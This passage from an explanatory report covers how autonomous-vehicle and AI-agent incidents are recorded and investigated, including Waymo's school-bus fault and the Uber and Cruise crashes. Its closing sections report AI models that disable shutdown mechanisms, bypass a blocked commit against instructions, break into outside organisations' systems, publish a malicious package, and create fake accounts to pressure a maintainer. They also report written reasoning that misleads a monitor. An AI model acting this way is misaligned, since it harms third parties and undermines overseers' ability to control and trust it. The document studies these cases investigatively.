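Researchers can still study companies that keep their mileage private by looking at the mix of crash types. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort crashes from every company that files federal reports, and compared 828 of them, from 2021 to 2024, with a national sample of crashes of human-driven vehicles.

Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn through oncoming traffic, the share was less than half the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, it was at most 56% of the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into the driverless car about eight times as often as it ran into the vehicle ahead.

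Such shares don't measure how often the cars crash, because left-turn crashes would also become a smaller share if a fleet had twice as many crashes of every other kind. But Waymo's injury crash rates show a similar pattern, with 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at junctions and 97% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

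Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, although 13 crashes are too few to rule out equal rates. These data would be very hard to reconcile with a doubling of rear-end crashes, the possibility raised earlier for cars that surprise the drivers behind them by braking without visible reason.

Jang's study also shows how easily an analyst could misread the crash data. Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver when a car is driverless, but Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped its driverless service in 2023, entered "remote". Selecting only "none" therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies. Whether a car was towed is a poor measure of severity, because companies tow cars that are barely damaged but can't resume driving themselves. The companies' wording also led to errors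 in the language model's classifications. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result.

### Conditions and companies outside the record

These results describe one company's cars on city streets with almost no snow. Waymo leaves motorways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered reportable, but that number can't be judged without knowing how many miles the cars drove. The averages also can't rule out the failure described earlier, in which the whole fleet fails at once.

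New conditions have already revealed faults. In May 2026, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 vehicles, by Waymo's count. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes a recall a month later of 3,871 vehicles that could drive on motorways. A fault can justify a recall without having caused many crashes, and years of good driving on dry city streets would not have exposed either of these.

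Teoh and colleagues share Koopman's concern that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. At Waymo's current injury rate, the total number of injury crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than five miles for every mile driven by a human that they replaced. That calculation leaves out passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus and any effect of congestion on other drivers.

### The school-bus fault

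American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside such a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), shows that the regulator learned of the event from the media, as the crash-reporting order had produced no report because there was no crash.

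NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened already, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses, a reasonable aim given the complaints about robotaxis obstructing fire engines, and this had caused no known trouble with school buses before the release. Afterwards, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

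Engineers identified the fault in October, and a Waymo safety committee approved a special update on 30 October. The update passed the company's validation, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

Austin's school district was meanwhile collecting evidence from cameras on its buses. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from Austin ISD's lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district that updates were in place. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The updates were not fully installed until 17 November, so some of the five cars may not yet have had the new software.

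The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district's police told Fox Business that Waymo refused. The company said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Waymo owned all of the vehicles and had finished installing the remedy more than three weeks before the filing.

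The violations continued on the morning of 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo in Austin met a school bus loading children on the other side of the road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary investigation report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise the car from a distance. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

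On the facts known so far, the November update could not have prevented this. It changed how the car weighs blocking a bus against staying put, but here the car had stayed put until a person gave it wrong information. An engineer could therefore truthfully report that the original fault was fixed, even though children still faced the same danger.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Five of these were new in eight weeks that included the Christmas holidays, which suggests that the update reduced the problem but did not end it.

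In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. At least 14 of Austin's first 24 violations happened before that date, so the majority after the fix must include later incidents or incidents in other cities.

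Most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software fix, but this does not show that the fix made things worse, because the period after it was much longer than the roughly two months the faulty release had been in wide use. If there had been 20 incidents in the first eight weeks and 30 in the next 24, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had halved. Even then, the fix would not have solved the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the query has produced no finding and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March.

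Waymo's overall injury record is excellent, but it doesn't reflect the specific fault that endangers children around school buses. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds miles but no injuries, so it very slightly lowers the injury rate. Even if one of these cars had seriously injured a child, Waymo's count of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and the reduction would have gone from 95% to 93%.

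School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district has recorded thousands of violations for passing stopped school buses in a school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so analysts need a rate per bus encountered to tell which is more likely to pass a stopped bus. A week before the recall, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

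## Recording and reconstructing what the system did

In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin committed a school-bus violation because a remote assistant answered its query incorrectly. Without a record of that query, investigators might have blamed the November software update instead. A bystander could not have distinguished between the two causes, which require different repairs.

To reconstruct what an autonomous system did, an investigator needs six kinds of record:

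- The sensor input, such as camera images and radar returns, which shows what the system could have detected.
- The system's internal picture of the scene, including the type, speed and predicted path it gave each object.
- The options it weighed, and its reasons for rejecting the others.
- The commands it sent, and what the brakes and steering then did. A difference between the two suggests a mechanical fault.
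- The exact version of the software, the map and the settings.
- Any human input, from a hand on the steering wheel to a remote assistant's reply.

These records also need a common clock. If the camera's clock is half a second behind the brake log's, a car travelling at 30 mph will seem to have started braking almost seven metres from where it really did.

Investigators can interview a human driver after a collision, but a driverless car may hold the only record of what happened, as SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes. SAE International's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs)* recommends recording 39 data elements that cover what the system "saw" and "did". In an end-to-end network, the system's internal picture of its surroundings is the hardest part to recover, because engineers can store the network's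 intermediate numbers but may not know what they represent.

### Flight recorders, crash recorders and the DSSAD

The recorder in the new UN rules is the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It is more like the crash recorder already fitted to many ordinary cars than the aircraft black box people often compare it to.

| | Flight recorder | Car's crash recorder | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
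| When it records in detail | Throughout the flight | In a severe crash | Around a collision or other trigger |
| Main contents | Dozens of flight measurements, with cockpit sound on a companion recorder | Speed, braking, seat belts, force of the crash | Whether the software was driving, faults, vehicle motion, detected objects, images |
| Time covered | At least 25 hours | Seconds | A log of events, plus seconds of detail around each trigger |
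| Who controls the data after an accident | State investigators | In the United States, the car's owner or lessee | Depends on national law |

A flight recorder records continuously and overwrites its oldest data, so it does not need to detect an accident in order to record one. Its casing can survive an hour in a fierce fire. Under international aviation rules, the state investigating the accident takes charge of the recorder, so the airline does not choose which parts of the recording to show.

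A car's crash recorder saves a few seconds of data when triggered. According to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), the trigger is typically a crash severe enough to deploy the airbags, so hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record. The data might include the car's speed when it crashed, but the UN rule for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, excludes location, date, time and information about the driver.

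Governments and carmakers still disagree about how often crash recorders should take readings. A car at 30 mph travels nearly seven metres between readings if its recorder takes two a second, and 1.3 metres if it takes ten. A UN working group chose ten a second in March 2026 despite the industry's objections about the burden, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but sampling rates were still in dispute in June.

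### What the UN rules make a car record

The DSSAD keeps two kinds of data. The first is a log of time-stamped events. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists activation and deactivation of the driving system, exits from its operational design domain, and fallback responses, such as pulling over after a fault. Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government while experts were still drafting the rules, add requests for a person to take over, severe failures and detected collisions. This log is enough to establish whether a person or the software was driving, which in Britain helps to determine who is liable.

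The second kind is a detailed recording around a trigger. The guidance gives collisions as an example, and Chen and Hynd add fallbacks that the system starts itself. The recording includes the vehicle's motion and sensor data. Chen and Hynd's specification also covers the driver's inputs, the surroundings and the health of the system, so that regulators can compare what the car did with the claims in its safety case.

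In April 2026, a correction to the draft proposed making images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. The working group on automated driving accepted the change, the UN's expert body on automated vehicles approved the amended drafts in May, and the full forum adopted them in June. The amendment to the global technical regulation repeats that interval. The summary of the matching amendment to Regulation No. 185 includes only the word "Mandatory", but that word fills the same gap in an equivalent table, so the interval is almost certainly the same. Neither text binds manufacturers yet.

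The failure to record near misses is a bigger gap than the length of the recording. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed triggering a recording based on time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Carmakers and suppliers filed a position paper on the proposal. In March 2026, the working group left near misses for a second phase because members first had to clarify the concept.

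A car approaching stationary traffic at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds when it is 20 metres away, even if it is already braking gently and will stop in time. A two-second threshold would therefore trigger detailed recordings in many ordinary queues. But without some such trigger, a car could drive past a school bus and just miss a child without a detailed recording being made.

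A recording is also useless if fire destroys it or it expires. As of February 2026, the working group had not decided whether storage must be fire-resistant. A copy held outside the car would help, and draft guidance on access allows one if people can retrieve the data through a publicly standardised interface.

Chen and Hynd expected the UN rules to require records to be kept for a defined period. Under German road traffic law, for example, companies and owners must delete an automated car's record of who was driving once it is six months old, but must keep it for three years if the car was in an accident. Someone who discovers an injury late, or doesn't realise at first that a driverless car contributed to a crash, might not ask for the record until after the six months have passed.

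### Whether the cost is reasonable

The European suppliers' association CLEPA welcomed the UN rules but objected to the amount of data they require. CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* warns that excessive retention could raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle design and create compliance bottlenecks. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation adds that the global draft has no detailed cost-benefit analysis and that small manufacturers could bear a disproportionate burden.

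The objection is weak for the images alone. A compressed video stream of five megabits a second takes up about nine megabytes in 14 seconds, so eight cameras would produce about 70 megabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card. The objection is stronger for cloud storage. If each of a million cars had one trigger a week, the clips would add up to about 3.6 million gigabytes a year, and most would show nothing important. A manufacturer could store less in the cloud by keeping clips in the car and uploading only those from crashes.

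Investigators would often prefer the raw sensor data. Ebert and Weyrich gave a rate of 100 gigabytes per kilometre for one stereo camera, so 14 seconds at 30 mph would take up about 19 gigabytes. Requiring every privately owned car to keep this much for every trigger would be hard to justify. A robotaxi company already collects such data to train its software, so an order to preserve the data after a crash would cost the company much less.

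### Replaying the log

With enough of the raw data, engineers can feed the logged sensor input into the same version of the software and watch it process the scene again. In the umbrella example, they could pause the replay when the woman steps off the kerb, see whether the software has detected her, and look at the path it predicted for her.

The engineers should first check that the replay produces the same outputs as the original log. There are several reasons why it might not.

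Timing is the most common problem with replay. Camera images, radar readings and map data reach different parts of the software separately. Suppose that on the road a busy processor delivered an image 100 milliseconds late, and the planner used the previous one instead. A faster computer in the laboratory might deliver the image on time, and at 44 mph the replayed car would then brake two metres earlier. The replay would not show the fault because it did not reproduce the delay that caused it.

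Some planners also choose random candidate paths to evaluate, so engineers need to store the number that started the random sequence. Even without randomness, parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding can then change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a very slightly larger result than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The difference rarely matters, but it can change how the system classifies an object when two categories have nearly equal scores.

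Missing data also make it harder to reconstruct what the system did. Compression changes individual pixels, which may affect a neural network even when a person sees no difference. If the company has since overwritten the model, replaying the scene shows what the new model does, which may differ from what the old one did.

The actions of software agents are harder to reconstruct, because many agents depend on a language model that another company runs and may withdraw. Their logs need to include the instructions, the model's replies, and every request to other software and its result. During a replay, engineers must supply the stored results instead of letting the agent repeat its actions, since it might otherwise pay the same invoice twice.

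Replay can also test a repair, but only until the new software acts differently from the old. If the new software brakes earlier, for example, the logged images no longer match what the car's cameras would have recorded, because they come from a car that kept going. From that moment engineers need a simulator, with all the weaknesses described earlier. If a replay with the original software doesn't match the log, the log is the better evidence of what happened, although the mismatch may point to a timing fault.

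### The Uber crash in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. A test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Soon afterwards, the local police chief, who had seen the video, said the crash would have been hard for a human or computer driver to avoid because Herzberg had come out of the shadows.

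According to the NTSB's 2019 report, however, the car's data showed that the software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
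| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere after each change, otherwise along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them each time it changed the object's classification. Although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object. When it kept one classification long enough to build a history of her positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people who cross the road outside a pedestrian crossing.

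The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second. The company wanted to prevent needless hard stops after false alarms, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

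Rough arithmetic helps to separate these faults. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away from her. Even with instant maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop and would have hit her at around 18 mph. The delay therefore probably made the crash much worse, but removing it would not have prevented the impact. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped, so the wrong prediction was the fault that mattered most at that point.

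Video and speed data alone would have shown an investigator that the car failed to brake, but not the discarded histories or the one-second rule. The seven seconds of images in the new UN rules would have covered the whole period from first detection to impact, but investigators would still have needed the company's own logs, and engineers to interpret them, to explain what happened.

The record of the operator's behaviour was just as important. A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down repeatedly, and Hulu's records showed that a television programme had been streaming on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and gave her distraction as the probable cause.

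The NTSB also blamed an inadequate safety culture at Uber. The testing division had no safety manager to assess risk. It had reduced the crew from two people to one in the autumn before the crash, leaving nobody to notice that the remaining operator had stopped watching the road. Managers could review the recordings from inside the cars but rarely did. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with Volvo's system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

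Uber later ran updated software on the sensor data from the crash. The new software classified Herzberg correctly about 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. This is good evidence that it would have recognised her, but weaker evidence that the repair would work for other people crossing the road, because engineers who know how one recording ends can tune the software until it passes that test.

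Prosecutors had much of the same information about Uber, but in March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Nobody at Uber other than Vasquez faced charges. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

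In Tempe, investigators obtained a detailed record and the company cooperated. Five years later, Cruise also had a detailed record, but regulators did not promptly learn its contents.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. Koopman and Widen write that Cruise tried to present this as a freak event nobody could have foreseen. They argue that a vehicle that has just struck someone should not move until it has established where that person is.

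Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, used the car's data to explain the second movement. The software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, so it made the car pull over. One of the car's cameras still showed the woman's legs, but the software was no longer tracking her. Video from outside the car could show it dragging her, but not that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact.

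By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had also hired. That day Cruise's representatives met officials from the city, the state and NHTSA. They planned to play the full video and "let the video speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections disrupted the video in some meetings.

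California's motor vehicle department said it had seen only footage that ended when the car first stopped. It learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to show the department the whole video. Even if this is right, it doesn't excuse employees who knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and waited for officials to notice it in the video.

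Connection problems cannot explain Cruise's other omissions. The company left the dragging out of both the account it gave journalists and its first written report to NHTSA. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

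Quinn Emanuel, which reported before that admission, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive them. Cruise paid for the inquiry, which is a reason for caution, although the report is harsh about the company's managers. Nobody had deleted or altered the video. A better recorder would therefore have made little difference unless regulators could obtain its contents without relying on Cruise to select and describe them.

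### Who should hold the record

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states, as aircraft do. Their proposal covers care robots and toys as well as cars. If a care robot doesn't respond when someone falls, its record should show whether it missed the fall or detected it and did nothing.

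They argue for institutions to investigate accidents as much as for equipment to record them. Aircraft recorders have made flying safer because independent investigators read them, interview witnesses and publish what they find. Most robots have no equivalent of the NTSB. A black box that only the manufacturer can open would help it improve its products, but a customer would still have to trust the manufacturer's account of an accident.

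Several arrangements could reduce this dependence. German insurers have argued for an independent trustee that would hold data from automated cars and release it to anyone with a legitimate claim. A regulator could instead require companies to send it the complete record within a day of a serious crash. Under that rule, Cruise's officials could not have relied on a video played over a poor connection to disclose the dragging.

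A simpler method would show whether the record had been altered without requiring the company to hand it over. Straight after a crash, the car could send an outside body a hash, a short code calculated from the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if the company later changed the file, its new hash would not match the one sent. The method would not help if the company withheld the file or never recorded the important data.

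One of carmakers' two main objections to wider access is privacy. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the global UN draft gives "authorized entities" access to DSSAD data without defining who they are, what legal process they must follow or how anyone will prevent misuse. It is particularly worried that location data could be available on the car's screen, where a former partner or a car thief could use it to find out where someone lives. The later guidance partly addresses this. It lets the screen show when the driving system was switched on or off, but subjects those times to data protection rules.

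Images raise a further problem because they show bystanders, who never agreed to be recorded. Recording fourteen seconds around a crash is a modest intrusion, and the people shown may need the evidence themselves. An ethical black box that recorded continuously in someone's bedroom would be much harder to accept. Winfield and Jirotka's comparison with aircraft is weakest here, because pilots are recorded at work and a care robot's user would be recorded at home. The robot could overwrite ordinary recordings within hours and keep only those from around an accident. But that would depend on a trigger, and a robot that failed to detect a fall would probably not trigger its own recorder.

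The other objection concerns trade secrets. The Alliance says that safety cases, incident reports and DSSAD data together could reveal a company's technical approach to competitors and give opponents in American lawsuits extensive evidence. It wants regulators to collect only the minimum they need, bind reviewers to confidentiality and publish redacted versions.

These conditions are reasonable for source code or a full set of internal logs, but less convincing for the basic facts of a crash. A competitor would learn little from knowing that a car stopped, moved again and dragged someone for 20 feet. Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to want secrecy, but an injured person needs the record in order to sue. If investigators had confidential access to the detailed logs, they could check whether the company's public account was true without making the logs public.

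## Judging a machine's decision after an accident

Even with a complete and honest record, investigators must still determine what caused the harm, why the system chose the action it did, and whether it should have chosen another. In the Cruise crash, the data showed that the car dragged the woman by pulling over, and why its software chose to pull over. No log could show whether a car that has just hit someone should move at all, because that depends on a standard of conduct.

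Everyday language mixes these questions together. "The car failed to brake" sounds like a statement about causes, but it also suggests that the car could and should have braked.

### What caused the harm

Investigators usually begin with the but-for test, under which an event caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, the one-second braking delay in Uber's software made the Tempe crash more severe but did not cause the impact, because the car was already too close to stop.

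The but-for test fails when two events are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose two warehouse robots each put a 60-kilogram crate on the same shelf at the same moment. The shelf can hold only 50 kilograms, and it collapses on a worker. If only one robot had placed its crate, the shelf would still have collapsed, so under the but-for test neither robot caused the collapse.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of cause that handles accidents in which either of two acts would have been enough. The investigator lists the relevant facts as variables and writes equations for how they depend on one another. If robots A and B each put a crate on a shelf that either crate alone would bring down, the only equation is that the shelf collapses if A or B puts down its crate. An act can count as a cause if it would have made the difference in a suitably altered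 version of events. If B had kept hold of its crate, the collapse would have depended on whether A put its crate down, so A's act is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B's. Halpern's 2015 revision is stricter about which alterations count. Under it, the two acts together are the cause, and each act is part of that cause.

The result can depend on which variables the investigator includes. Suppose a car's software misses a pedestrian and never sends a command to brake, and a mechanic later finds that the brakes were broken. Under the but-for test, the software's failure did not cause the collision, since the car would have hit the pedestrian anyway. Most people would still blame the missed detection, because the broken brakes were never used.

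Halpern's revised definition can reach the same answer. It lets the investigator hold fixed the fact that, in the actual crash, the brakes never failed to respond to a command. With that held fixed, detecting the pedestrian would have stopped the car, so the missed detection was the cause and the broken brakes were not. But if the investigator's list includes only "brakes broken", and not "brakes failed to respond to a command", the same definition makes the two faults a joint cause. The difference matters to a court that has to divide the damages between a software company and a brake manufacturer, though a repair shop can ignore it and fix both faults.

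### Why the system chose as it did

When a machine follows hand-written rules, engineers can find the rule that produced the action. Farrell and colleagues note that these symbolic systems are often more transparent and easier to verify than learned ones, but usually don't scale as well. For a learned system, investigators have to rely on indirect explanations.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affected the network's output. Software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the image accordingly. If a car hit a woman carrying an umbrella and the map is brightest over the umbrella, the network may have been relying on the umbrella rather than her legs. The map doesn't show how the network classified her, since a bright patch over her is equally compatible with "pedestrian" and "signpost".

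Some saliency maps depend very little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned values in trained networks with random ones, and several popular methods still produced much the same maps. These maps largely traced the edges of objects in the picture, and an investigator could easily have mistaken them for an explanation of the decision.

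A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "the car would have braked if the umbrella had been closed". Engineers can check whether this is true of the system by editing the image and running the software again. But many such statements can be true at once. The car might also have braked if the street had been brighter or if the pedestrian had been walking more slowly. The company's lawyer could therefore cite the poor light and the family's lawyer the umbrella, both accurately.

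Language models that work as agents usually write out their reasoning before each action. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read and probably the easiest to trust too much. Researchers at Anthropic tested such reasoning in 2025 by adding hints at the answer to questions they gave to DeepSeek R1 and their own company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that written reasoning can look complete and still leave out what decided the answer.

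A system's behaviour alone is weak evidence of why it acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on investigating AI models after incidents, distinguishes mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly violates the user's intent. The article lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped doing this when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

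The article proposes treating each possible motive as a hypothesis and testing its predictions. In one case, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a change to a software library, but existing errors blocked it. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the block instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never advised someone else in that position to leave the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers then let it choose a narrow review that would miss the shortcut. It did not choose that review more often after taking the shortcut, so they found no substantial evidence that it was hiding anything, though they note that it might have recognised the test.

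### When Anthropic's models entered real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The tests required the models to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. Their instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

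Anthropic initially regarded the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. In September 2026 it published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew that verdict. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written.

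The but-for test does not help to choose between the two verdicts. Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments as intended would have prevented every incident, but the incidents also would not have happened if the models had stopped. To decide how much the models' conduct mattered, the company had to find out why the models carried on. It mainly read their actions and written reasoning. It also replayed the transcripts of three incidents from chosen points, sometimes after editing the evidence in them.

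| Model | The target, according to its written reasoning | What happened in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, almost throughout | Signs that the target was real did not stop it, but a flat statement did |
| Internal research model | A simulation, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that it assumed was part of the exercise | It attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorised this |

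The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. The model put a malicious package into a public software library, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. Researchers later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such evidence after about 1% of its actions.

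That gap somewhat overstates the bias. During the incident, the model had been wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access, which would have affected how it read the evidence. The fresh copies saw the evidence without any context.

The replays avoid this problem because they keep the context and change only the evidence. They amount to a but-for test of the stated reason. If the model attacked because it took the target for a simulation, signs that the target was real should have made it less likely to attack. Researchers added such signs just before the model committed to the attack. The share of replays in which its reasoning included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the attack stayed at about 45%.

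When researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This fits recklessness better than deliberate deceit, because the model would attack a target that might be real but not one it had been told was real. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

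Anthropic also searched the model's internal activity for signs of unspoken doubt, using a tool that translates this activity into sentences. The model's reasoning referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and in 19% of these the tool produced a signal that the environment was real. The tool's output can be fabricated, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

Written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that checks transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when researchers had removed the reasoning. Yet Anthropic writes that it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience of interpreting them. This preference is odd, because Anthropic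 withdrew the July verdict in the same assessment for relying on written reasoning. The replays depend less on the model's account of itself and are the most persuasive part of the assessment.

### When the developer is the judge

Anthropic designed the tests, ran them on its own models and rated the results in a table it calls subjective. Its staff used language models to classify most of the outputs and could not check them all by hand. The company had an obvious interest in its conclusion that the incidents were serious but involved no new kind of misalignment, and that current training methods could probably deal with the particular faults.

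The assessment also includes much that a company protecting itself would have left out. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded it for giving up when a task had no legitimate solution, and one without. Anthropic released the version without them because employees found it much more usable, and now calls removing the exercises a mistake. It also admits that its first search for incidents missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. It discovered this while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

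Anthropic's candour does not make its account independent, though. Readers cannot know which experiments it decided not to run. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check its reading of that incident, but they cannot rerun the model under the original conditions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes a related complaint that incident reporting in general relies on public data and so misses sensitive records such as a model's reasoning.

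METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview employees. Such access matters because a reviewer who sees only the company's own report can do little more than check its logic. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the text, though it made no redactions.

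The best outside evidence so far comes from a different incident with the same model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed.

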